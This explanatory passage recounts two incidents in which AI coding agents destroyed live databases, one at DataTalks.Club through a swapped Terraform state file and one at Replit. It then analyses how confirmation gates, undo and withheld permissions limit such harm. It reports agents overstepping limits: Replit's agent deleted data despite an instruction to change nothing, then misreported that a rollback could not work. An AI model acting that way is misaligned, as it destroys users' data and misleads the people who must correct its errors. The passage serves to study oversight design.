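In February 2026 a coding agent deleted the live systems of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform, including a database with two and a half years of students' work. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (Grigorev, 2026) is a detailed account by the engineer responsible, and Fortune (2026) also reported the case.

Grigorev was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems and tracks them in a state file. The state file was on an old laptop, so Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began creating duplicates. Grigorev stopped it, told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and then copied over the old state file for comparison. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which meant that `terraform destroy` now covered the real platform. It announced that it would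 run this command because that would be cleaner than deleting items individually. This seemed logical to Grigorev, and he let it run.

The automatic snapshots disappeared with the database. Amazon's support staff found one that Grigorev could not see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev says everything came back, but if this was the previous night's 2 a.m. snapshot, it would have lacked any work students submitted in the 21 hours before the deletion. Faster support added about 10% to Grigorev's cloud costs. Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, tests every day that one can be restored, and runs all destructive commands by hand.

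In a better-known case from July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, despite an instruction to change nothing, according to Fortune (2025). It then told the user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work, although Replit's documentation, which The Stack quoted, listed database changes among the things a rollback covered. Lemkin tried it and wrote that "the rollback did work", in a post that LatestLY reproduced. These reports don't establish whether every record came back.

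### How much confirmation undo can replace

The effect of undo can be expressed in the same terms as a gate's. If people notice a share n of harmful actions in time, and the system can fully reverse a share r of those, then

remaining harm = h(1 − nr)

Even a perfect undo (r = 1) can therefore reverse only the mistakes that people catch in review, and in the test of silent coding defects people fixed only 39%. Its advantage over confirmation is that it takes people's time only when they reject something. Confirming 10,000 actions would take 44 hours at 16 seconds per decision, the time people needed for the simplest approval screen.

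Relying on undo is risky because the errors it can't reverse may cause most of the damage. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 actions are harmful. Ninety are reversible and lose €10 each, while ten are irreversible and lose €1,000 each. The ten irreversible actions account for €10,000 of the €10,900 total loss, or 92%, so reversing all the others would save only 8%.

These two views are compatible if irreversible actions are few and easy to recognise, because the agent could then ask only about those and take the others without asking. If they made up 3% of the 10,000 actions, confirming them would take 80 minutes. This approach seems workable in coding sessions, where a rough search for irreversible commands matched only 0.3% of tool calls. But in Waghmare and Sufi's replay of office and customer-service tasks, the gate would have required confirmation for 22% of calls. Simulating file backups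 before the agent appended text removed only one of the 1,904 confirmation requests.

It can also be hard to recognise when a command is dangerous. `terraform destroy` would have been an acceptable cleanup with one state file but was a disaster with another. A confirmation would not necessarily have helped, because Grigorev saw the command coming and let it run. Withholding a password or storing backups where the agent can't delete them offers protection even if nobody recognises the danger. Separate backups rarely interfere with the agent's work, but withholding permission to send email also blocks the messages it should send.
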